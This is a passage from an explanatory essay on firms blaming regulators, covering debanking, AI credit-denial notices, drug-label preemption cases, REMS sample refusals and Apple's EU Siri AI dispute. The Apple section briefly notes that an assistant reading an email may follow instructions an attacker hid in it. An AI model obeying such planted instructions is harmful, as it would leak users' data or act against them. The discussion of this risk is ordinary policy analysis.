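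A bank that acted under regulatory pressure therefore can't publish the letter that would prove it, and customers can't tell when a bank is exaggerating the pressure because they can't see whether such a letter exists. The regulator can disclose more, but the OCC quoted from the banks' internal policies without saying which bank had written which, and published none of its own letters to them. Readers can't check the quotations against the full documents or find out whether an examiner had asked for a given policy.

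Regulators can choose to release more. In February 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also supervises banks, published 175 documents about its supervision of banks that engaged in crypto activities or sought to, including letters asking banks to pause those activities. The documents support the banks' account of crypto at some FDIC-supervised banks, but they don't show what OCC examiners told the nine largest national banks or explain the restrictions on coal or firearms.

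In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to stop using reputation risk in supervision. The proposal would also forbid their staff from encouraging banks to close accounts because of customers' political or religious views, or solely because a customer's lawful business was politically disfavoured. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) reports that a final rule removing reputation risk took effect on June 9, 2026. Its summary of events up to then includes the OCC's preliminary findings but no final report. It also describes warning letters from the Federal Trade Commission to payment networks, an order from the Small Business Administration to reinstate customers, and a growing number of proposed state laws.

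After the rule change, a bank that keeps a restriction can no longer blame reputation-risk examinations. But if banks drop their restrictions, that would not prove that supervisors had caused them, because the government is now pressing banks in the opposite direction. The OCC has said that it will hold banks accountable for unlawful debanking and consider their record when they apply for licences. A bank that reopens accounts in 2026 may be doing so because the old pressure has gone or because of the new pressure.

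### The nearest box on the form

A person who is refused a loan usually can't see how the lender decided. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give American applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Lenders give these reasons in an "adverse action notice", which also covers decisions like cutting an existing customer's credit limit. The notice is meant to expose discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances.

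Regulation B includes sample forms that lenders may use to explain credit denials. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts 23 listed reasons on one form, plus a space to write in another reason. The listed reasons are the ones lenders most commonly consider, such as insufficient income or poor credit references. A machine-learning model may use information that none of them describes, such as where an applicant shops.

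Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of her profession. The lender's software ranks the factors that counted against her and matches the top ones to the reasons on the form. The form has no box for profession. Because profession helps to predict income, the software selects "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" instead. The lender has now filled in an official form with a plausible reason, but the applicant might ask for a smaller loan and be refused again because of her profession. She also has no reason to ask whether the lender should count her profession, even if most people in it are women and the model in effect penalises them.

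The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, has rejected the lender's likely defence that it used the government's own form. It did so in two circulars. The first, in 2022, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use a model too complex for them to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on the form if it is inaccurate. It must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason. According to the circular, a lender that refuses someone because of their profession would probably break the law by citing insufficient income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

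The American Bankers Association replied that banks already understood they couldn't use inaccurate reasons from the form. That is a fair reading of the law, since the CFPB was largely repeating the official commentary on Regulation B, which had already ruled out "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". A bank that did this could therefore hardly claim that the rule was unclear.

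In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, that it wanted to reduce the burden of compliance and that guidance should not create new obligations. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026, and the CFPB's page for the 2023 circular is marked as archived.

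The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the circulars only explained it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the notices. Other federal agencies, state attorneys general and, in some cases, borrowers can still enforce the law. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn guidance in lawsuits.

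In practice, though, a lender that ticks the nearest box faces less risk than it did in 2023. The CFPB has said it will limit its enforcement to what statutes require and will not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. One of the 2026 amendments also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so discrimination can no longer be proved under it from a policy's unequal effects without proof of intent. The stated reason therefore matters more, since an applicant who suspects discrimination has fewer other ways to show it.

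The notice has limits even when a lender follows the law carefully. The lender must name the factor that counted against the applicant, but doesn't have to explain why that factor predicts repayment. Different methods of ranking a complex model's factors can produce different answers, so the lender may choose a method that happens to favour familiar reasons. The lender may also find that the model relies on a pattern that nobody at the company intended. It still chose to use the model, and it must still give the applicant the real reason.

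### Who can see the evidence?

Lehman's internal documents showed what Repo 105 was for, but not whether it met the accounting standard. Investors saw them only after losing their money, and only because the bankruptcy court had appointed someone to search the files. In the debanking dispute, banks and their regulators hold similar documents, and the letters and internal emails about a particular account might well show who first proposed closing it. While those stay secret, neither side's explanation should be taken on trust.

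The credit rules require a lender to record its reason when it makes a decision and to give that reason to the applicant, so the stated reason becomes available without a bankruptcy or a leak. The applicant can't compare it with the model, but an examiner or court with access to the model can. If the lender wrote "insufficient income" and changing only the applicant's profession reverses the result, the lender would have to explain why.

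## What has happened in pharmaceuticals?

In the United States, a drug's manufacturer writes its label, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the exact wording before the drug goes on sale. The label includes the leaflets for doctors and patients as well as the sticker on the bottle. When a patient sues over a missing warning, the company can argue that the FDA fixed the wording. The Supreme Court rejected that argument from a brand manufacturer because the company could have strengthened the warning by itself, but later accepted it from generic manufacturers because they could not. Brand manufacturers have also cited FDA requirements when refusing to sell samples of their drugs to generic competitors.

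### The warning Wyeth could have added

In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by "IV push", an injection directly into a vein. Some of the drug entered an artery, where it causes irreversible gangrene. Doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm.

The label warned that injection into an artery could lead to gangrene and amputation. It did not specifically warn about IV push, although evidence at the trial showed that clinicians could almost eliminate the danger by using a drip. A drip starts with saline, which won't flow properly if the tube isn't in the vein. A Vermont jury found the label inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

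Wyeth's defence was preemption. The US Constitution gives federal law priority over conflicting state law, so a company isn't liable under state law for failing to do something that federal law prohibited. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three.

The case depended on a regulation called "changes being effected". A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label, but this regulation lets it add or strengthen a warning as soon as it files its application. The FDA can reject the change later. Wyeth argued that it could do this only in response to "newly acquired information", and that Levine had identified none. But the FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new information, and Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. The Court concluded that Wyeth could have analysed these cases as they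 accumulated and strengthened its warning.

Wyeth's best evidence was its correspondence with the FDA. In 1988 Wyeth proposed new wording about injection into arteries, based on changes the FDA had suggested. In 1996 the FDA told Wyeth to keep the existing wording, and in 1998 it said the printed label "must be identical" to the approved text. Those letters look like an order only when read alone. The Vermont courts found that the 1988 wording was no stronger than the old warning, and the federal government conceded that the FDA seemed to have rejected it for formatting reasons. The trial judge found no evidence that either the FDA or Wyeth had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between IV push and a drip. The missing warning was therefore an implementation choice, though Wyeth may have made it through neglect.

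The three dissenting judges thought the FDA had intended to prevent a stronger warning. They also blamed the physician assistant, who had given more than the recommended dose and continued after Levine complained of pain. Her mistakes are relevant to whether a better warning would have helped, which the jury had already decided, but not to who controlled the label.

The federal government took Wyeth's side. In 2006 the FDA had said, in the introduction to a new regulation, that lawsuits like Levine's threatened its role. The Court gave that statement little weight because the FDA had reversed its long-standing position without a reasoned explanation or a chance for the public to comment. A regulator's view of its own rules is useful evidence, but it can be wrong, and here the correspondence was more informative.

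### Why the excuse worked for generic manufacturers

Two years later, generic manufacturers used the same defence and won. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the cases of Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, who were prescribed metoclopramide in 2001 and 2002 and took the generic version. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, an often irreversible movement disorder. In 2004 the manufacturer of the brand-name version, Reglan, added a statement to the label that treatment should not exceed 12 weeks, and in 2009 the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning. The women argued that the generic manufacturers should have warned of the danger earlier.

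Federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand's. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the generic manufacturers would have broken that requirement if they had strengthened the warning on their own. They couldn't obey both federal and state law, so the women's claims failed.

The FDA argued that the companies could have asked for its help to strengthen the label on both the brand and generic versions. The majority replied that asking would not have satisfied state law, which required a safer label. That is a reasonable way to decide who is liable for the label, but no rule stopped the companies from asking the FDA, so not asking was still their choice.

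The Court later extended the defence from a drug's label to its composition. According to Justia's summary of *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), a jury awarded more than $21 million to a patient who suffered a severe skin reaction to generic sulindac, a painkiller. The Supreme Court reversed the award because a generic drug must have the same active ingredients, dosage form and strength as the brand-name drug. It rejected a lower court's argument that the manufacturer could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling the drug. Under that argument, almost no company could use the defence, since nearly all of them could stop selling their products.

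Wyeth and the generic manufacturers gave courts almost the same explanation, but it was true only for the generic manufacturers, which had to copy another company's label. As a result, if the clinic had injected Levine with a generic version of Phenergan, she would probably have lost her case against its manufacturer, even though the injury and the missing warning would have been the same.

### Proving that the FDA would have refused

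A brand manufacturer can still win by showing "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. The Supreme Court clarified this standard in a case about Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. Reports had linked long-term use to unusual thighbone fractures. According to Midpage's case summary, *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), Merck proposed in 2008 to mention fractures in the label's list of adverse reactions and its precautions section. The FDA approved the first change but rejected the wording of the second as inadequate. It invited Merck to submit a revised version, but Merck withdrew the application and changed only the list of adverse reactions.

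In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company must prove two things, according to SCOTUSblog. It must have given the FDA all the reasons for adding the warning that state law demanded, and the agency must have replied that it would not approve that warning. A company that never proposes a warning will therefore struggle to blame the FDA for the missing warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has met these requirements.

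Merck had proposed a warning, but the courts still disagreed about what the FDA's answer meant. A district judge found that Merck had met both conditions, but the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reversed that decision in 2024. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the FDA's letter could be read in two ways. The FDA may have thought the science didn't yet link Fosamax to the fractures, in which case it would probably have refused any warning about them. Or it may have objected that Merck's term "stress fractures" described the wrong injury, in which case it might have accepted better wording. The appeals court held that in a close case it had to choose the reading that went against the company.

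Merck (2025) asked the Supreme Court to intervene, objecting that this "heavy" presumption revived the kind of heightened standard the Court had already rejected. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025) reports that the refusal left the appeals court's decision in place for 1,046 cases. The refusal did not make the presumption a national rule. Merck has a fair complaint, since the FDA wrote the unclear letter and Merck bears the consequences. But Merck could have found out what the letter meant by submitting a revised warning.

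Later events can complicate the evidence, as in a recent dispute over Pfizer's contraceptive injection Depo-Provera. Women sued because the label didn't warn of meningioma, a type of brain tumour. Pfizer replied that the FDA had rejected its request to add a warning (Jones, *Pfizer says it couldn't have warned about tumor risk in Depo-Provera lawsuits*, 2025). Pfizer had applied again in June 2025, and the judge postponed a ruling until the FDA answered (Northern District of Florida, *CMO No. 7*, 2025). The FDA approved a warning that December, and the judge asked both sides what difference this made (Northern District of Florida, *PTO 30*, 2026).

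The approval shows that the FDA was willing to accept a warning by the end of 2025, but it doesn't prove that the FDA would have accepted one earlier, because the evidence about the tumours might have grown in the meantime. A judge would need to compare the data and wording in Pfizer's two applications to decide that question. Pfizer and the plaintiffs' lawyers agreed a settlement, dated July 22, 2026, that covers many of the cases, according to the Northern District of Florida's *Case Management Order No. 14*.

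Another 2026 decision gives brand manufacturers more freedom to change their labels, which makes it harder for them to blame the FDA. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled that a scientific paper can count as newly acquired information even if it appeared before the FDA approved the drug. LexBlog's *Drug & Device Law* blog argues that the ruling is wrong. One argument for that view is that the FDA could have considered such a paper when it approved the label. But if such papers didn't count, a company that failed to notice an important one would benefit from its own oversight.

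In June 2026, the Supreme Court was more favourable to a pesticide manufacturer in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* explains that the decision rests on a clause in the pesticide law that expressly overrides state requirements. Congress has never passed such a clause for prescription drugs. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims* concludes that the ruling doesn't directly change the *Wyeth* test for brand drugs.

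### Refusing to sell samples

Some drugs are too dangerous to sell with only a warning on the label. Since 2007, the FDA has been able to require the manufacturer to run a safety programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). It may involve training doctors, monitoring patients or supplying the drug only to certified pharmacies. The programme for the cancer drug Pomalyst, for example, is meant to prevent harm to a foetus. GAO's *Generic Drug Development* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted 74 active programmes covering 523 drugs. In 35 of them, the manufacturer had to make sure a pharmacy or clinic was specially certified before supplying it with the drug.

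A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that it delivers the same amount of active ingredient in the same time as the original. The company generally needs 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand drug for the tests, and usually buys them from a wholesaler. If the brand manufacturer has restricted distribution, the generic company may have to ask the manufacturer for samples. The manufacturer has a strong reason to refuse, since generics can cost 75% to 90% less.

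*Overview*, an FDA presentation by Coleman, describes several ways in which brand manufacturers reportedly kept samples from competitors. Some argued that the REMS prohibited the sale or that they had no obligation to sell. Others set conditions that generic companies found impossible to meet, or restricted what wholesalers could sell to competitors. A company that says it has no obligation to sell is admitting that the refusal is its own decision, while one that says the REMS prohibits the sale is blaming the FDA.

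The FDA rejected that explanation. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts*, Gottlieb wrote that generic developers should be able to get samples even when a REMS limits distribution. From 2014, the FDA offered to review a generic company's testing plan. If the plan was as safe as the REMS, the agency would write to the brand manufacturer confirming that a sale would not violate the REMS. Federal law already prohibited companies from using these restrictions to "block or delay approval" of a generic.

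But the FDA's letters didn't oblige anyone to sell, and as of October 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had never brought a case over a refusal to sell. It had only filed briefs supporting generic companies' right to continue two lawsuits. So a brand manufacturer with a letter was free to sell but faced little pressure to do so.

### What the FDA's list showed

In May 2018 the FDA published a list of inquiries from generic companies about access to samples. Citeline's *REMS Abuse Website* counted 164 inquiries about 52 drugs, and 21 letters from the FDA confirming that a sale would be safe. The most inquiries were about Celgene, with 31, and Actelion, with 26, according to RAPS's *FDA Begins Naming Firms Accused of Stalling*.

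By February 2019 the list covered 54 drugs, of which 25 had a REMS that limited distribution. Any brand manufacturer that restricted samples of the other 29 was therefore following its own policy or contracts. This is stronger evidence than a company's stated reason, because generic companies reported the same problem even when the supposed cause was absent.

The figures, however, count inquiries, not confirmed refusals. The FDA didn't investigate them, and some generic companies may have contacted it without first asking the manufacturer. Officials at two of the five brand manufacturers GAO interviewed said they didn't know of any requests for their companies' listed drugs. The list also can't show how often brand manufacturers cited the REMS as a reason for refusing.

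### Were safety and liability good reasons?

Brand manufacturers had a serious safety argument for refusing to sell to competitors. Thousands of doses of a drug that can harm a foetus would leave the system designed to control them, and the manufacturer would have to trust a competitor to handle them properly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017) notes the related argument that the FDA requires restricted distribution only for drugs that would otherwise be too risky to sell. Some manufacturers also told the FDA that they feared violating the REMS themselves. Before the FDA reviewed a competitor's testing plan, refusing to sell could have been honest over-compliance.

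Brand manufacturers have more difficulty citing safety concerns after the FDA has confirmed in writing that a generic company's plan is safe. Three of the five brand manufacturers GAO interviewed said that these letters resolved their safety concerns, and two of the three asked generic companies to get one. This is consistent with a sincere concern about safety, but a group representing generic companies complained that brand manufacturers had turned the letters into one more requirement. If a manufacturer set a new condition after receiving a letter, that would suggest safety was not its main concern.

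Manufacturers could also fear liability if a competitor mishandled the drug and injured someone. The FDA's letter didn't address this, since confirming that a sale complies with a REMS doesn't protect the seller from a lawsuit. This fear might justify asking the buyer to accept responsibility for its own tests, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to sell on any terms. It is also unrelated to what the REMS required.

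One brand manufacturer told GAO that it limited distribution of drugs that had no REMS because using certain pharmacies was efficient. That may be a good commercial reason, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't make an exception for a generic developer.

A REMS could also delay competition after a generic company had obtained samples and finished its tests. If a REMS included certain safety measures, the law required the brand and generic manufacturers to run a shared programme unless the FDA granted a waiver. Brand manufacturers said that agreeing on a shared programme was complex, and GAO acknowledged that companies had to settle costs, confidentiality and liability. But one generic company said that brand manufacturers wouldn't meet with it, and another said that negotiations took almost two years. The legal requirement to negotiate explains some delay, but refusing to meet would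 have been the brand manufacturers' own choice.

### How the CREATES Act changed the rules

In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets a generic developer sue a brand manufacturer that won't sell it enough samples on reasonable terms. The manufacturer can't charge more than the drug's most recent wholesale list price or add conditions, and must deliver within 31 days of receiving a proper request.

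If a REMS restricts the drug, the generic developer must first get the FDA's authorisation by showing that its tests will be as safe as the REMS requires. The FDA has 120 days to decide, so the process can take about five months. Congress in effect gave the safety decision to the regulator instead of a company that could profit from refusing to sell. The Act also states that supplying samples doesn't violate a REMS, and it protects the brand manufacturer from liability if the developer fails to handle them safely. The manufacturer therefore can't easily use either concern to justify a refusal.

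A developer that wins in court gets the samples and its legal costs. If the manufacturer had no legitimate business reason for delaying, it must also pay a penalty of up to the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay. If a drug earns $1 billion a year and the manufacturer delivers the samples six months late, the penalty could reach about $500 million, more than the profit from waiting. The manufacturer has a defence if it had no stock, or if the developer could buy enough samples from wholesalers on reasonable terms.

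Some evidence suggests that the Act has made samples easier to get. In the first lawsuit under it, Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics for samples of Galafold, which treats the rare Fabry disease. Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* notes that Teva dropped the case after Amicus agreed to supply them. Citeline's article of the same title reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorisations since the Act and denied only two. Developers with weak plans may not have applied, but the figures suggest that generic companies could usually test restricted drugs safely.

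The effect on competition is less clear. Before the Act, the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate that REMS and other restricted distribution programmes cost the United States $5.4 billion a year. That figure doesn't measure what the Act saved, and the number of authorisations doesn't show how many generics reached patients or how far prices fell. The FDA has taken down its list of inquiries, explaining in *Access to Product Samples* that the law now directs complaints to the manufacturers and the courts. The list was the simplest public count of complaints, so it is now harder to tell whether refusals have become rarer.

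## What has happened when technology companies blamed European rules?

Apple says a European law is keeping its new AI assistant off iPhones in the EU, but the regulator that enforces the law says Apple alone made that decision. Google removed a link to its maps to comply with the same law. Meta held back an AI assistant after a privacy regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. Cookie banners are an older, more familiar example, and researchers have measured how much of their design the websites chose.

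### What the Digital Markets Act requires of Apple

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to stop the largest technology companies from using their control of a platform to favour their own products. It applies only to particular services of companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as "gatekeepers". The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists Apple's designated services as the App Store, the Safari browser, and the iPhone and iPad operating systems, iOS and iPadOS.

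Article 6(7) of the Act requires interoperability. If a gatekeeper's own products can use a feature of its operating system, the gatekeeper must let other companies' products use it free of charge. For example, if Siri can send a message through another app on an iPhone, Apple must let a rival assistant do the same, provided the user consents. The gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate security measures, but it must justify them. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. Apple's turnover exceeds $400 billion, so in theory a mistake could cost it more than $40 billion.

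### Why is Siri AI missing from European iPhones?

Apple unveiled Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, on 8 June 2026. The same day, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software, and gave no date for a later launch.

Apple's argument is about security. It says regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the Act would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. An assistant with that access could read and send messages, make purchases and open files. Apple adds that security researchers have already shown how attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

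The danger is real, because an assistant that reads an email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in it. Asking for the user's consent does little to prevent this, since the user agreed to trust the assistant without knowing about the attacker. But Siri AI would have much the same access, so Apple also has to show that its own protections work and that rivals couldn't match them. The protections it describes, processing data on the device or in its own secured cloud, do more to limit who can see the data than to stop an attacker from hijacking the assistant.

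Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which rival assistants would reach the same features as Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports Apple's claim that its proposal complied with the Act while limiting the data assistants could access. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and roll out the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

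Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stops Apple from introducing new products. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, and that a police officer wouldn't exempt a driver from the speed limit either.

Apple and the Commission are probably describing the same plan. Suppose Siri AI could handle messages, purchases and files from the first day, while rivals got access to messages after six months, purchases after 12 and files after 18. Apple could fairly call that a phase-in, but the Commission could also fairly call it an exemption, because for 18 months Siri AI would have features that its rivals lacked, which Article 6(7) prohibits. The Commission also feared that Apple would use the head start to entrench itself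 in a new market.

Under the Act, the Commission can suspend a duty that threatens the economic viability of a gatekeeper's business in the EU, and can grant exemptions for public health or public security. Apple doesn't invoke any of these exceptions in its statement.

Regnier's account, however, seems to leave out the intermediary that Apple had designed. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* quotes him as saying that Apple asked for an exemption "instead of trying to find a suitable compliance solution". In its answer to citizens, the European Commission claims more narrowly that Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply with the Act. Neither side's statement includes the proposal, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission objected only to the 18 months or also to the intermediary. If it rejected the intermediary too, Apple has a stronger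 complaint, because the Act expressly allows necessary security measures.

In April 2026 the Commission proposed measures for Google that would let rival AI services act inside apps on Android phones, for example by sending an email or ordering food. The proposal gives some idea of how the Commission interprets the duty. It supports Apple's claim that regulators want rival assistants to be able to control other apps, but it doesn't show that they want this without safeguards.

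The Act requires equal access, but withholding Siri AI was one of several lawful options. Apple could also have launched a reduced version that used only features already open to rivals, or waited until the intermediary was ready and launched both together. Waiting would also have left European iPhones without Siri AI for a time, so the Act may explain part of the delay, if not all of it.

### What the Mac comparison can show

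Apple said from the start that EU users would get Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Aymeric (2026) reports in *Siri AI* that by October the assistant was answering in French on Macs sold in Europe. Mayo (2026) notes in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* that the Mac and Vision Pro don't fall under the same gatekeeper requirements as the iPhone.

In this comparison, the company, the assistant and many of the customers are the same, but the legal duty differs. If data protection law, the EU's AI Act or a lack of translations were keeping Siri AI out of Europe, European Mac owners wouldn't have it either. Apple is therefore probably telling the truth when it says the DMA is why it treats iPhones differently.

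Apple's decision to launch Siri AI on Macs but not iPhones can't show that the DMA forbids it on iPhones. Apple would have made the same decision if it thought equal access was dangerous, wanted to keep its best features from rivals, or wanted to put pressure on the Commission. The Mac launch also can't show that equal access would be safe on an iPhone, because Article 6(7) doesn't require Apple to give rivals equal access on the Mac.

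Apple's decision to make some devices depend on others has extended the effect of the dispute to products outside the duty. Siri AI on an Apple Watch needs a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI, so it is unavailable on watches in Europe, although the Commission hasn't designated the watch's operating system. In October 2026, Apple also withheld HomeView, a smart home hub, from the European Union. MacRumors' *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union* (2026) reports that Apple did so because Siri AI was unavailable on iOS in the region.

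### The dispute after June 2026

Tim Cook, Apple's outgoing chief executive, held a video call on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who oversees digital rules. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) found little sign of agreement. By mid-August the Commission had published its answer to citizens, which *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) contrasted with Apple's account. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI for European iPhones.

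In June Apple complained of regulators' "refusal to engage constructively". By 13 October it said it was "working constructively with the EU", but still gave no date. The dispute apparently remained unresolved in early December 2026.

The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman suggested in October that Apple was counting on frustrated customers to push the Commission to change its position. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, cautions that this is Gurman's assessment, which Apple hasn't confirmed. Internal emails about customer pressure would support Gurman's theory, while records of engineers working steadily on the intermediary would count against it.

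Apple had also blamed the DMA in 2024 when it delayed Apple Intelligence, an earlier set of AI features, on European iPhones. According to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026), that delay lasted from October 2024 to April 2025. The EU didn't amend the DMA during the delay, so the DMA can't have forbidden those features outright. Siri AI may be a harder case, because it can do more inside other companies' apps.

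### The missing link to Google Maps

Article 6(5) of the Act prohibits Google Search from ranking Google's own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. In March 2024 Google removed the link between the map in its European search results and Google Maps. People could still open Google Maps through the "Directions" button or its website, but this was less convenient.

The European Commission accepts that Google made this change to try to comply, but says it "has not endorsed, let alone imposed" the change. Google had proposed it, and the Commission was still assessing it.

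The Act required Google to stop favouring its own services, but it doesn't mention map links. Google could perhaps have let people choose which map service opened when they clicked, but it couldn't be sure that the Commission would accept that design. Removing the link carried less legal risk, so caution could explain the decision. Such caution looks more reasonable given that, a year later, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Google's search results still favoured its own services.

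A less charitable explanation is that Google chose an annoying design so that users would resent the law. But the change also hurt Google by making its own product less convenient. Internal records of the alternatives Google considered would help decide between the two explanations. If its engineers had built a menu of map services and its lawyers had thought it lawful, caution would be a weak explanation for the design Google chose.

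The Commission has its own motive for disowning the change, since it wouldn't want to be blamed for a broken map. It can issue binding instructions on how a gatekeeper must comply, but it didn't impose a design for these links. It neither approved nor rejected Google's version, which left Google responsible for a decision it couldn't be sure was right.

### What did the Irish regulator ask Meta to do?

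When Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024, it could cite a specific request from a regulator. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to delay training its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Meta agreed, then announced that it couldn't launch the assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being. It said that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience".

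The regulator's request was about training. In its public statement, the regulator welcomed Meta's decision to pause the training and did not ask Meta to withhold the assistant. Meta chose to agree to the request, which was not a binding order, though it had little practical freedom to refuse a regulator that could investigate and fine it. Meta itself also judged that an assistant without European training data wasn't good enough to release.

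In March 2025 Meta launched the assistant in the EU after all, using a model it said it had not trained on EU users' data, so the request hadn't made a launch impossible. Meta's earlier explanation may still have been sincere. The European version was limited to text at first, and after nine months Meta may have decided that a weaker product was better than none.

The training went ahead in May 2025. By then Meta had revised its notices to users and made its objection form easier to use, and a court in Cologne had refused to block the plan. Regulators could take at least part of the credit for the easier objection process, but they were less responsible for the missing assistant.

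The Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training, while the Commission wanted Apple to open the same features to rivals at launch. Both companies withheld an assistant, but only Meta could cite a regulator's request for a delay, and that request covered only the training.

### Who designed the cookie banner?

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies remember what is in a shopping basket, while others let advertisers follow people from site to site. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires a site to get consent before storing or reading a cookie, unless the cookie is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required that consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count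 as consent.

A site that tracks its visitors must therefore ask them first, but the site chooses whether to track them and, largely, how to ask. A site that uses only strictly necessary cookies doesn't need a consent banner. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, removed its banner in 2020 by dropping all non-essential cookies. A newspaper that depends on advertising would lose far more money by doing this, so it has a good commercial reason to keep its banner.

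In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues studied the designs that websites chose for their consent pop-ups. They collected 680 pop-ups, made by the five most popular suppliers, from the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. They checked each against three minimum conditions drawn from European law. Visitors had to consent through a clear action, rejecting all tracking had to be as easy as accepting it, and the site couldn't tick optional boxes in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions, and about half had no button for rejecting everything.

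The researchers also tested whether these designs changed people's answers, by showing different pop-ups to 40 participants as they browsed. Removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed options on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Showing the pop-up as a bar across the page or as a box that blocked the page made no difference. The sample was small, but the effect of hiding the button was large, so sites that earn money from tracking have an obvious reason to hide it.

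If Nouwens and colleagues read the law correctly, it prohibited the other 88% of designs, so no site could blame the law for them. Sites could have disputed part of that reading. The GDPR explicitly requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but it has no equally explicit rule about refusing. Some owners of small sites may also have bought a ready-made pop-up believing it was what the law required.

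These figures describe the first years of the GDPR, and regulators have since acted on the missing "reject all" button. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because they made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Google added the button in Europe a few months later. The law required consent both before and after that change, so Google could have offered the button earlier.

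In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Visitors would be able to refuse with a single click, and a site couldn't ask them again for six months. Browsers could eventually send a visitor's choice automatically. Sites could also do some low-risk things without consent, such as counting their own visitors. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments to become law.

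The proposed changes address problems caused by both lawmakers and websites. Allowing sites to count their visitors without consent would remove banners that the existing rule requires for little benefit. Requiring one-click refusal would address designs that the sites chose. Abolishing the consent requirement entirely would remove the annoying banners but also let sites track people without asking.

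### Three different claims

A company that says "due to regulation" may mean that the law forbids a product, that compliance is costly, or that the company disagrees with the regulator's interpretation of the law. The first claim is false if the company could lawfully release some version of the product. Apple's headline, "Due to DMA", suggests the first claim, but most of the statement below it supports the other two.

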